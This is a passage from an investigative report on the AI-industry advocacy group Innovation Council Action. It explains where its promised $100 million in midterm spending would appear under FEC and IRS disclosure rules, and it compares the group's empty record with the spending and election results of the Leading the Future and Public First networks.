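The rule is easy to avoid. It does not apply to online ads, to an ad that runs in August before a November election, or to one that praises Trump's AI framework without naming a candidate. Its donor requirement can also fail to reveal who paid. In *CLC Alleges Dark Money Group Illegally Concealed Donors* (2026), Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter disclosure, described a 501(c)(4) called Conservatives Network that spent more than $600,000 on an ad supporting Eric Schmitt in Missouri's 2022 Senate primary, did almost nothing else, and then went dormant. More than three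 years later, the public still did not know who had provided the money.

### Gifts to super PACs and state committees

If Innovation Council Action had given money to a super PAC, when the gift became public would have depended on the super PAC's filing schedule. Monthly filers have until the 20th of the next month to report a gift, and quarterly filers have until October 15 to report gifts they received during the summer. Gifts from the last three weeks before the 2026 election did not have to appear until December 3.

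Some super PACs take advantage of this schedule. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes Lead Left PAC, which spent more than $2.4 million on ads in Democratic primaries and timed its reports so that voters would not learn who had paid for them until the primaries were over. Campaign Legal Center accepts that this is currently legal. But the tactic only delays disclosure of the donors' names, and super PACs must still report the ads within a day or two.

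If Innovation Council Action gave money to a super PAC, its original donors would stay hidden, as they did when Budowich's earlier nonprofit gave $62 million to MAGA Inc. The group would not have to name them on Form 5, because a nonprofit files that form only if it buys candidate ads itself. A group that wants to keep its donors secret is therefore safer giving to a super PAC than buying the ads.

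Money for governor's and state legislative races usually appears in state records rather than federal ones. The Campaign Legal Center searched Florida's database and found a state committee called American Mission Florida, which had supported Byron Donalds for governor. Its only contributor was Leading the Future, a federal super PAC that must also report its payments to the FEC. If a nonprofit had given money to the same committee, the gift could have appeared only in Florida's database.

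### The annual tax return

A nonprofit's Form 990 is the only official record that covers all its spending, but it can arrive long after the money is spent. According to the IRS's *Annual exempt organization return*, the form is due on the 15th day of the fifth month after the nonprofit's accounting year ends, and any organization can get an automatic six-month extension.

If Innovation Council Action uses the calendar year, its 2026 return is due on May 17, 2027. With an extension, the deadline becomes November 15, 2027, more than a year after the midterms. A different accounting year could push the date into 2028. The group's 2025 return would have been due no later than mid-November 2026, but it would cover only the months before the launch.

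The return shows total income and spending, so it should show whether the group ever had close to $100 million. It also lists larger grants to other organizations and the five highest-paid outside contractors. Most other costs appear only as totals for categories such as advertising or travel. The public version does not name a 501(c)(4)'s donors.

### How much election work the tax law allows

A 501(c)(4) can't spend its whole budget on elections, but the exact limit is unclear. The common rule of thumb, that election work must stay below half, is somewhat lenient.

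The tax code requires a 501(c)(4) group to operate "exclusively" for social welfare. Under a 1959 regulation, campaigning for candidates isn't social welfare, but a group meets the "exclusively" test if it is "primarily" engaged in promoting the common good. The IRS therefore concluded in a 1981 ruling, *Rev. Rul. 81-95*, that a 501(c)(4) may do some election work as long as something else is its main activity.

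No regulation says how much political spending is too much. In 2015, the head of the IRS said a group was safe if it spent less than 49 percent of its money on politics, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's decision in *Freedom Path, Inc. v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025). In that case, the IRS argued that the limit was significantly lower but refused to give a number. Tuck, Dickerson and Reid (2025), in *Nonprofits Face Uncertainty Over Political Activity Rules*, advise that IRS guidance and past practice suggest a limit of 40 percent of a year's spending.

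Under the lawyers' more cautious standard, a $100 million budget would have allowed $40 million of election work instead of nearly $50 million, and $100 million of election work would have required a $250 million budget.

If the group had spent $10 million on elections in 2026, it would have needed at least $10.4 million of other spending to keep election spending below 49 percent of its total, or $15 million to keep it within 40 percent. That other spending could have gone to lobbying, which 501(c)(4)s may do without limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*. A group spending heavily on candidates should therefore also have been doing a lot of other work, and people in Washington would probably have noticed some of it.

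It is also unclear what counts as election work. When an ad doesn't ask for votes, the IRS considers whether the ad names a candidate, runs during a campaign and targets the voters in a particular race. It also considers whether the ad mentions a specific bill or coincides with a vote in Congress. If the group had run an ad in September thanking a congressman in a close race for backing Trump's AI framework, the IRS might have counted it as election work even though the FEC would not have counted it as an independent expenditure. If the ad had run in the week of a vote on preemption and asked people to call the congressman's office, it would have looked much more like lobbying.

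In 1967, the IRS ruled that an organization whose main activity was rating candidates did not qualify as a 501(c)(4). Innovation Council Action planned other activities besides its scorecard, so the ruling would not necessarily have disqualified it. But using the scores to choose whom to help or attack would make it harder to present the scorecard as purely educational.

The court in the *Freedom Path* case held in September 2025 that the IRS's test was unconstitutionally vague, but it did not find a suitable replacement. Congress has barred the IRS from writing new rules on the subject since the 2016 fiscal year. Law360's *Freedom Path, Inc v. Internal Revenue Service et al* reports that at a hearing in May 2026, the government was still asking the court not to set a bright-line test. Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, argues in *Demanding Disclosure from Dark Money Nonprofits (Freedom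 Path v. IRS)* that "exclusively" should be read literally. If the court agreed, a 501(c)(4) might not be able to do any election work.

A group planning its 2026 spending could also expect any consequences of exceeding the limit to be years away. The dispute over Freedom Path is partly about its spending on a 2012 Senate race, and it was still in court 14 years later.

### Where $10 million would appear

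If Innovation Council Action had spent $10 million in September 2026, how easily an outsider could find the spending would depend on how the group had used the money.

If the group had bought its own candidate ads and the first had run on September 15, its report would have been due by the end of September 17. If it had given the money to a super PAC, the gift would have become public in mid-October, before the election. Both would have been easy to find by searching FEC records for the group's name.

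The most important gap in a search for election spending is a grant to another nonprofit, which would be much harder to trace. If that nonprofit had then given the $10 million to a super PAC, the super PAC would have named the nonprofit as its donor, and Innovation Council Action might not have appeared in any FEC record. The public would have had to wait for Innovation Council Action's tax return to learn of the grant. However, a hidden grant would have been a poor way to reward or punish lawmakers, who are unlikely to thank or fear a group if they don't know the money came from it.

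The group would have had to report television issue ads to the FEC within 24 hours if they named federal candidates and ran in those candidates' districts after September 4. The FEC would have received no report of ads that praised the president's policy without naming a candidate. A reporter could still have found those purchases, because television stations must keep public files on who buys ads about national political issues, but the files are spread across many stations.

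Searching Meta's and Google's ad archives for a group's name can miss ads it ran under another name. State Democracy Defenders' *Bipartisan Coalition Backs Complaint Against Musk's PAC* (2025) describes a complaint that Building America's Future, a group backed by Elon Musk, ran Meta ads under the name "Progress 2028". According to the complaint, the ads appeared to support Susan Crawford, a candidate for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, but were meant to damage her. Still, $10 million of AI ads from an unknown advertiser would probably have attracted attention, especially from reporters already following the industry's money.

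Spending on events, polling and paid influencers would show up least in public records. The group's tax return might name a public relations firm it had hired, but it would not list the influencers the firm had paid. Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, has reportedly paid lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry.

The dates in the table assume that the group uses the calendar year for its taxes.

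| How the group spent $10 million in September 2026 | Record that would show it | Deadline or likely date | Would the original donor appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own ads for or against candidates | FEC Form 5 | Within 48 hours of an ad running, then a quarterly report by October 15, 2026 | Possibly, in the quarterly report |
| Gift to a super PAC | The super PAC's FEC report | October 15 or 20, 2026 | No, only the group's name |
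| Grant to another nonprofit | The group's Form 990 | May 17, 2027, or November 15, 2027 with an extension | No |
| Television issue ads naming federal candidates, from September 4 | FEC Form 9 | Within 24 hours of an ad running | Only if the donor gave to further the ad |
| Other television issue ads | Station files, then a total on Form 990 | Soon after the purchase for station files, 2027 for Form 990 | No |
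| Meta or Google ads | The companies' ad archives, and Form 5 if the ads urged a vote | Soon after the ads started | Not in the archives, but possibly on Form 5 |
| Events, polling or paid influencers | Form 990, mostly as totals | May 17, 2027, or November 15, 2027 with an extension | No |

As of early December 2026, the group could have spent $10 million in September on grants, polls or influencers without any official record being public yet. Spending $100 million that way would be much harder, because so many people and organizations would have received the money.

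### What Transformer's tracker covers

The zeros for Innovation Council PAC in Transformer's campaign finance tracker are reliable, but the tracker would not necessarily show spending by the nonprofit.

Transformer's *AI Policy FEC Tracker* collects new filings from the FEC every six hours. It follows PACs that Transformer has linked to the AI industry, and it shows their spending on candidates, transfers between them, and donations by employees of the big AI companies. It uses the forms filed by candidates' committees and PACs, including the quick reports that PACs file on campaign ads. Its list of sources does not include state records, tax returns, or Forms 5 and 9, the forms on which a nonprofit reports its own ads.

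If Innovation Council Action had bought candidate ads itself, the ads could have been listed on the FEC's website but missing from the tracker. A gift from the group to a super PAC would have appeared in the tracker only if Transformer was already following that super PAC. So an empty search of the tracker doesn't prove that the nonprofit spent nothing. These gaps don't undermine the June article, because Irwin had also searched federal records for the nonprofit.

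### When the amount is public but the vendor isn't

Even a super PAC that reports every dollar can leave voters unsure who received the money. In May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed an FEC complaint against two of Leading the Future's super PACs: American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats.

By the end of April, the super PACs Think Big and American Mission had reported spending $6.7 million and $4.4 million. Think Big had paid almost 97 percent of its money to a company called Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had paid about 94 percent to another called Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies had registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and used mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website or any apparent client outside Leading the Future's network.

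The super PACs reported buying a wide range of services from these two new companies, including television ads, polling, text messages and direct mail. The Campaign Legal Center argued that other firms must have done the work and that the super PACs should have named them. It suggested that those firms might have wanted to avoid public criticism for helping to oppose AI regulation, or trouble with politicians who expect vendors to work for only one party.

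The companies' shared registration date and lack of other clients make this a plausible complaint, but the law is less clear. In a 1983 opinion, the FEC said a campaign did not have to list everyone its media firm paid, because the firm was a separate business that negotiated at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The FEC has since penalized campaigns that used a vendor as a front. For example, Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, admitted sending payments through his media firm to hide his use of a phone-bank company connected to the white supremacist David Duke.

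However, in 2022 three Republican commissioners voted to dismiss a complaint about MAGA PAC, a different committee from Budowich's MAGA Inc. They argued that a committee must name the final recipient only when the first company is merely a conduit. By that standard, the result would depend on whether Lantern and Summit Ridge did any real work themselves, which public records don't show.

The super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they have complied with campaign finance law, according to *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026). The FEC has not been able to decide who is right. *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported on December 2 that the FEC needs four commissioners to approve enforcement and has only two. More than 300 cases are waiting, and nearly a third of them are close to the five-year deadline for action.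 A Senate committee has approved two nominees who would give the FEC enough members if the full Senate confirms them.

Because the FEC was short of commissioners, a nonprofit that failed to report its ads in 2026 also had little reason to fear quick punishment from the agency. But the reporting rules remained in force and the Justice Department could still bring criminal cases, according to the Congressional Research Service. A large campaign of unreported candidate ads would have been hard to hide, because voters, opponents and reporters would have seen the ads.

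## What has the group said and done in public?

Since its launch, Innovation Council Action has run a small website and an active X account, sponsored a policy event, and taken on a policy adviser and a lobbyist. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of the promised midterm campaign, and neither the super PAC nor the scorecard has appeared.

### The website and the "hoaxes"

In March, the group described its work on its website as promoting Trump's drive for innovation and prosperity in the United States, according to a launch story carried by the syndication site ArcaMax. Soon after, Popular Information called the group's website "barebones" and noted that it featured materials created by the Trump White House.

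The newsletter also found that the group had created other pages and later taken them offline. On those pages, the group dismissed concerns about AI displacing workers, data centers' energy use and AI safety as "hoaxes". Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had indexed the pages, and traces of deleted pages can remain in search results.

Bing normally needs public access to pages to index them, so these were probably more than a private draft, though they could have been test pages that somebody put online while building the site. Popular Information did not report who wrote them, how long they were up or why the group removed them. It quoted only the word "hoax", which makes the arguments hard to judge. Somebody can reasonably think that forecasts of mass unemployment are exaggerated, but "hoax" implies that the forecasters are lying.

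Calling worries about data centers' energy use a "hoax" also conflicted with Trump's own request that Congress protect households from higher power bills. The group may have taken the pages down for this reason, but there is no direct evidence of why it did.

### Posts on X

X has been the group's main outlet. In June, Transformer found that the little activity it could see was mainly YouTube and social media posts. By November, Hashim reported, the group was regularly posting videos of David Sacks, Jensen Huang, and other skeptics of AI regulation.

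In the autumn, the group also took Sacks's side against AI companies that had called for the government to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Sacks strongly opposed the idea and warned of "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. For example, a large developer might support expensive safety requirements because it can afford them and its smaller competitors can't. The group repeated Sacks's argument on X.

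In the spring, Popular Information described the group as a creation of the AI industry. By the autumn, the group was opposing a request from part of that industry, which suggests it follows Sacks and the administration more closely than it follows the biggest AI companies. Its warning about self-interested companies would be more credible if the public knew which companies, if any, fund the group.

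### The Breitbart event

In August, Budowich appeared at an AI policy event held with Breitbart News, a right-wing news site with a large pro-Trump audience. He urged AI companies to listen to communities about electricity and water. He also cited the ratepayer protection pledge, in which big technology companies promised to cover the cost of power for their data centers so that other customers would not have to.

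Hashim, who linked to Breitbart's article about the event, wrote that the group sponsored it but did not give the price. This is the clearest example of the group paying for something other than its own office and staff, though an event like this normally costs a tiny fraction of $100 million. The speakers included Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. His presence suggests that the group was still on good terms with the administration, although Breitbart could have invited him itself.

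In the spring, on pages it has since deleted, the group treated concern about data centers' energy use as a deception. In August, Budowich, its leader, treated it as a concern that companies needed to address, and he offered the pledge as an answer. This message was more useful to Republican politicians, who have to face constituents worried about their electricity bills.

It is less clear that the group had changed its mind. The pages were already offline when Popular Information wrote about them, so the group had dropped the "hoaxes" language months before Budowich spoke. He may never have approved it. His August remarks also closely followed the policy of Trump, who had wanted to protect households from higher bills since at least March. A group set up to promote Trump's agenda would be expected to repeat that.

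The group's softer tone also applied only to electricity and water. Its later posts about a slowdown show that it remained hostile to new safety rules. Neither Hashim nor Transformer reported any new position on jobs. Budowich was asking companies to behave well and keep a voluntary promise, and he could do that while opposing state laws that would force them to.

### The influencer campaigns

Hashim reported that the Midas Project, an AI advocacy group that publishes Model Republic, had compiled evidence suggesting that a paid influencer campaign had amplified some of Innovation Council Action's videos. Ten days later, Model Republic published a broader investigation by Philip Dowdell, covering at least two dozen AI-related campaigns and more than 80 influencers who had probably been paid to take part.

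Dowdell traced the campaigns through their links. Influencers posted shortened links to articles, and a reader who clicked on one passed almost instantly through another address, mycreator.studio, before reaching the article. That address included a code for the influencer and the campaign, which made it possible to count the readers each influencer sent. Many of the links ended at pages whose web addresses included "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.

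Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company, pays people for each click or other action they generate, according to earlier reporting by *WIRED*. Dowdell also found terms in an archived copy of its software from December 2023 offering influencers fees for "conversions" such as clicks, sign-ups or donations. One influencer who had shared more than 100 of the tracked links publicly invited others to become paid influencers and posted a referral link to Urban Legend's website. The company declined to comment.

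This is good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns and that the influencers expected to earn money from them, but it does not identify the client. Model Republic connected some of the campaigns to Innovation Council Action partly because they promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the group's senior policy adviser. The group could have paid for that promotion, but so could a publisher who wanted more readers or another organization that liked the articles. Only one post both included an ad disclosure and named an AI group, which was Build American AI, the nonprofit connected to Leading the Future.

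The subjects of the campaigns don't show who paid for them either. Many of the promoted articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" and insufficiently aligned with the Trump administration. Others defended the administration's policy on selling AI chips to China. A pro-Trump AI group might well pay to spread both messages, but Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in the second. Three of the articles were cautious about AI or supported safety measures, so the campaigns probably had more than one client.

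The dates also make it unlikely that Innovation Council Action paid for everything. The campaigns had been running for more than a year by mid-November 2026, so the earliest began when the group had only just been set up and had not yet announced itself. The latest ended on November 10, a week after the election.

Even if the group paid for some of the campaigns, they would account for little of its pledge. Spending $10 million, a tenth of the pledge, on 80 influencers would mean paying each an average of $125,000, and Dowdell did not report any payments on that scale. The campaigns matter more as a sign that the group's material may have had help that the group did not disclose on its X account.

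### A lobbyist in Washington

In late October, Nicholas Elliott, the group's director of government affairs, registered as a federal lobbyist. Hashim cited this as one sign that the group had become more active.

Registration is generally due within 45 days after a lobbyist is hired to lobby or first contacts an official to do so. If the group followed the rule, Elliott's lobbying probably began no earlier than mid-September. By then senators were already negotiating over a bill that would override state AI laws. That was a late start for a group that had promised in March to help Trump's allies in Congress, unless others had lobbied for it earlier.

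The registration should also lead to one of the first official figures for the group's spending in 2026. An organization that employs its own lobbyists must estimate its lobbying costs every quarter, and the report for October to December is due on January 20, 2027. That report will cover salaries and other lobbying expenses, but not videos, events or advertising aimed at the public.

### The election record

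On July 9, three weeks after Transformer's June article, The Next Web still presented Innovation Council Action as a big spender, naming it alongside Leading the Future in an article about AI companies "pouring hundreds of millions" into the midterms. The article described tens of millions of dollars of spending by Leading the Future in races from Texas and Georgia to Illinois and Montana. For Innovation Council Action, it gave only the pledge of about $100 million and a list of "reported donors", with no spending figure and no race in which the group had spent money.

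Later checks have not filled the gap. The table gives the most recent result for each kind of activity.

| Activity | What the check found | Who or what, and when (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The group's own candidate ads in federal races | None | Transformer, June 17 |
| Ads on Meta or Google | None | Transformer, June 17 |
| Gifts to other PACs | None | Hashim, November 6 |
| Lobbying | One lobbyist, registered in late October | Hashim, November 6 |
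| A new super PAC | None | Web search, December 6 |
| A published scorecard | None | Web search, December 6 |
| News coverage of ads by the group | None | News search, December 6 |

Incomplete records probably don't explain the missing scorecard. In March, Macias wrote that the group had already developed one. The group might have used it privately to advise donors or shown lawmakers their own scores. But publishing it would have been easy, and a bad grade would have put more pressure on a lawmaker in public than in private. Transformer's June and November articles also don't name any candidate the group endorsed.

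A web search could more easily miss a super PAC, because a new committee could have a name that nobody connects with the group. The committee would still have had to report its donors and its ads. If it had spent heavily on AI in close races, reporters would have had good reason to find out who was behind it.

The evidence on candidate ads is weakest for the last weeks of the campaign, when ads would have been most useful. Transformer did its search in June, before the general election campaign, and in his November article Hashim specifically ruled out only recorded gifts to other PACs. But he also wrote that the promised money had never materialized, and the December news search found no large autumn ad campaign. A few small ads in one or two districts could have gone unnoticed, but tens of millions of dollars' worth almost certainly would not have.

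The group may also have made a late gift that was not yet public, since super PACs did not have to disclose their final pre-election gifts until nearly a month after Hashim's article. A large gift would show that the group entered the midterms at the last moment, but it would not explain why the group stayed out of the primaries.

The deadline for the group's 2025 tax return has also passed, unless its accounting year differs from the calendar year. The IRS can take months to publish a return, but a nonprofit must provide a copy to anyone who asks. The return would show how much the group had raised before it announced its plans. If the group normally took in $50,000 a year or less, it could instead have filed a short electronic notice without detailed accounts.

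## How does its record compare with AI groups that did spend?

Leading the Future promised more than $100 million in August 2025 and spent about $35 million on federal races. Its rival, Public First, spent at least $22 million. So it is not unusual for an AI group to spend much less than it advertised, but Innovation Council Action stands out because nobody has found any election spending by it.

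### Promised, raised, spent and left over

| Network | Pledged | Raised | Spent on federal races | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | More than $100 million (August 2025) | $75.8 million by its three main super PACs (early July 2026); more than $140 million with affiliates, by its own count (April 2026) | About $35 million (early November 2026) | Just over $20 million (after the election) |
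| Public First | No figure found | About $23 million by its three super PACs (June 30, 2026), besides the money in its nonprofit | $22 million to $27 million (October 26, 2026) | About $2 million in its super PACs (June 30, 2026) |
| Innovation Council Action | $100 million (March 2026) | Unknown | None found (June and November 2026) | Unknown |

These figures predate the post-election reports that super PACs had to file by December 3, so the final totals may be somewhat different.

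The $75.8 million figure for Leading the Future comes from a tracker run by Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter. Almost all of that money could have come from four people. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics, lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and another $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman. The network's own figure of more than $140 million included affiliates. One of them, the nonprofit Build American AI, does not report its income to the FEC and at one point had about $50 million, which would explain most of the difference between the two figures.

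By early July, the three super PACs had spent $24.7 million on candidate ads. They spent about $10 million more on the general election, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which drew on *WIRED* reporting. The total is about $35 million. Transformer's tracker showed only $27.9 million for the industry side on November 6. It was probably missing some late purchases, since Gage notes that it listed $3.2 million for the network's most expensive autumn candidate, while press reports put the figure at $4.8 million.

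If Leading the Future raised little after July, it paid out about $55 million over the whole cycle, roughly $20 million more than it spent on federal candidates. Part of the difference went to state politics, including $3 million to a Florida committee, according to an April Axios report. Much of the rest presumably went to staff, polling and consultants.

In the July figures, Public First's super PACs appeared to have spent $20.8 million after raising only $9.2 million, probably because super PACs report donations much later than ads. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that from April to June, one of the three super PACs raised about $3.4 million and another received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit Public First Action. That brings the total raised to about $23 million, enough to cover the ads and the $2.1 million the super PACs still had at the end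 of June.

Public First's later spending is less certain. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. If Leading the Future's share was the $24.7 million it had spent by early July, Public First's was $26 million. Public First had also spent $1.1 million on the general election by October 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of the same analysis. The lower figure in the table adds that $1.1 million to the July total instead of to the $26 million.

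Meta has its own committees, separate from both networks. The Brennan Center noted in 2025 that Meta had made its own pledge, alongside the $100 million Leading the Future expected to raise. Meta's committees have worked mainly in state politics, and each state keeps its own records, so their spending is hard to compare fairly with the federal figures in the table.

### Why the published totals disagree

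In mid-June, Transformer put Public First's spending at $13 million. Nine days later, the Fortune article *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) used Transformer's tracker to put the figure for "pro-safety" groups at nearly $28 million. Both figures can be right, because the first covers only Public First.

The nine days included the end of an expensive primary in New York. Public First had reached $20.8 million by early July, so its own spending accounts for at most about $8 million of the difference. The other $7 million or so came from allies that the tracker also labels "pro-safety". They include You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, and Dream NYC, whose donors work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

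By November 6, the "pro-safety" total was $44.4 million, which now included spending by two newer groups. Gage calls them AI populists because they object more to who controls AI than to the technology. Guardrails Alliance gets money from tech workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together's leaders include a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign. The groups that want stricter rules therefore outspent the industry's super PACs, but Public First probably did not on its own.

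Dates also cause confusion. A KERA News (2026) page last updated on August 24 put spending by AI super PACs at $43.3 million, citing OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money. Transformer's tracker had passed $50 million two months before that update. The KERA story first appeared on June 22, so its count is probably from then. After the election, Transformer's total was $72.3 million and White's was $79 million. These totals most likely differ because they cover different lists of groups.

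### Two nonprofits with $50 million

Innovation Council Action's closest equivalents are Public First Action and Build American AI, because all three are 501(c)(4) nonprofits. Each of the other two had about $50 million in hand at some point in 2026, though neither figure comes from a public filing. The Public First Action figure comes from Brad Carson, one of its leaders, who told Axios in April that the group had more than $50 million.

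At the time, Public First Action had disclosed one donor, Anthropic, which had given $20 million. Other donors must therefore have given at least $30 million. Anthropic's gifts had reached $40 million by November, according to Gage. Sledge reported that the company stipulated that its money could not be used for election work.

That condition still lets the nonprofit spend heavily on elections. Under a 49 percent limit, $40 million of policy work allows about $38 million of election work, as long as somebody else pays for it. The gift of nearly $10 million to one of its super PACs, Jobs and Democracy PAC, fits this arrangement. The super PAC's next report to the FEC listed the gift and named the nonprofit as the source. A similar gift from Innovation Council Action would have been just as easy to find.

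Build American AI, the nonprofit attached to Leading the Future, focused on policy. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* describes a multimillion-dollar campaign that would begin in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin and fund advertising, grassroots organizing, research, press coverage and public education. The group planned to expand the campaign as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027. It cited Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models and praised Texas Governor Greg Abbott for making data center companies pay for the power and other infrastructure they need.

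The group also launched a super PAC, Building the Future, to support and oppose state and federal candidates, but said it would focus on issues for now. Reporters had expected Innovation Council Action to adopt almost exactly this structure in the spring.

The nonprofit Build American AI listed the states, described the work and gave a rough budget for its campaign without naming a donor, so reporters and opponents can check whether the ads run. Budowich announced a larger sum than Build American AI had in the bank, but gave none of those details.

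The early signs for the data center campaign were poor. On November 3, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, almost 20 of them in Ohio. Those votes are at most a partial test of the campaign, because Build American AI was mostly preparing for next year's state legislation and may not have campaigned on the local measures at all.

### The primaries Innovation Council Action missed

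Leading the Future began well. In early March, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, had advanced in North Carolina's 1st District with $500,000 in help from the group. Two weeks later, AI and crypto groups "spent big and lost often" in Illinois, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). Leading the Future's support for two Democrats there had attracted attention in March; Melissa Bean won and Jesse Jackson Jr. lost.

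Public First may have made a difference in another North Carolina race. It spent about $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat who led by little more than 1,000 votes on election night and went on to win. Advertising is most likely to matter when the margin is that small, but almost anything else in the campaign could also have decided the race.

Innovation Council Action launched on March 29, promising to help Trump's allies on AI, but it apparently spent nothing on a race that suited it particularly well, the one for Georgia's 14th District. The seat opened when Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican opponent of preemption, left Congress. The Transformer tracker lists three payments totaling almost $690,000 that Leading the Future's Republican super PAC made between March 20 and 31 to support Clay Fuller, who won.

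The spending figures only partly support the White House's complaint that Leading the Future was helping Democrats. In Texas, it had spent only on Republicans by mid-March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Nationally, by early July, it had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats, as well as $8 million attacking Democrats and nothing attacking Republicans. But nearly all the attack money targeted one candidate in a Democratic primary, where the party could not lose the seat.

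### The fight over Alex Bores

That candidate was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who ran for Congress in the 12th District, in Manhattan. He had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI. Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties before she signed it. Leading the Future supported the final version but campaigned against Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stricter one, according to a CNBC article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office.

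Leading the Future's Democratic super PAC, Think Big, spent at least $470,000 against Bores in March, and Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent nearly the same amount for him by mid-April. By the primary on June 23, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million, and Stan put Public First's spending at about $15 million.

Other totals for the race differ. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks, which would put Public First's share at about $13 million. Rogelberg reported a total of $27 million, with $8 million against Bores and $19 million for him, but her figure includes other pro-safety super PACs. By either count, Bores's supporters substantially outspent Leading the Future. By Sledge's count, this race accounted for 42 percent of the two networks' primary spending.

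Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39 percent. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came a distant third. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. He had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores.

Leading the Future could claim a win when Bores, the politician it wanted to punish, was defeated, but the result alone doesn't show whether its attack ads contributed. Bores might well have lost without them, since Lasher had been the favorite and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to help him, more than Leading the Future spent. Or the attacks may have hurt Bores, and Public First's larger campaign may have made up some of the damage.

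Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both sides had fallen short. Leading the Future had not stopped a supporter of AI regulation from being elected, and Public First had not shown that a champion of regulation could win with its help. Bores lost but saw a benefit in the spending, telling The Intercept that it had drawn more attention to AI.

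Kovacevich also argued that these campaigns are partly meant to influence other politicians. By that measure, Leading the Future may have done better than the result suggests. A legislator considering a strict AI bill now knows that the industry may spend $8 million to end their career, but also that the other side may spend twice as much to defend them and that Lasher won while promising similar rules.

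### Safe seats in the autumn

After New York, both networks became much more cautious. For his October analysis, Sledge combined FEC spending records with independent ratings of how competitive each race was. He found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

*How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (The Intercept, 2026) reported that the networks had spent $8.5 million on the general election by October 26, compared with $50.7 million on primaries. Leading the Future accounted for $7.4 million of the general election spending. Using ratings from the analytics site FiftyPlusOne, The Intercept classed 31 percent of that, or about $2.3 million, as spending on competitive races. All of that $2.3 million was for one candidate, the South Carolina Republican Darline Graham. The network had $34 million in the bank at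 the time.

Most of the networks' primary money went to contests whose outcome was in doubt, so the 5 percent figure does not mean that they put the other 95 percent into safe races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that nearly three-quarters of AI and crypto money went to competitive races. Her figure includes primaries and the more than $64 million that the crypto industry spent on one Senate race in Ohio.

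The analysis also did not cover the last week of the campaign. If Leading the Future spent a total of about $10 million on the general election, some $2.6 million of it came after October 26. Stan reported that most of the $10 million still went to safe seats.

Public opinion is one explanation for the retreat. Sledge suggested another, that the groups were simply trying to make friends in Congress. A few grateful members can help stop a bill even if they can't pass one, and candidates in safe seats are the cheapest to support because they are almost certain to win.

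### What happened in November

Candidates backed by Leading the Future lost the three general election races that Gage counts as competitive. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Aaron Flint, a Republican for whom the network spent $590,428, lost in Montana's 1st District. Buckhout, the network's early success in North Carolina, lost to Representative Don Davis. Most of the network's winners were in safe seats. It also supported Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat who won in Florida's 25th District, where Public First had backed the Republican Scott Singer.

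Public First's results split almost entirely by party. The Democrats it backed won, including Manny Rutinel, who unseated a Republican in Colorado, and Scott Wiener of California, who had written an early state bill on advanced AI. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the main exception. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats on election night, and the network had made the same case for AI safeguards in both parties, so the results suggest that party mattered far more than the network's money.

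The same caution applies to Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, whose general election targets all lost. Gage counts this as 11 for 11, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both groups' lists, so there were 10 candidates. Nine were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, whose defeat is harder to attribute to the national mood.

The most useful comparison is with Alliance for a Better Future, which Gage describes as a pro-AI group that backs Republicans. It spent about $2 million on Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, and all three lost. Innovation Council Action had promised similar spending on a far larger scale, and if it had kept that promise, much of its money would probably have gone to losing candidates too.

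### The trouble with win rates

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, claimed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to the losing side.

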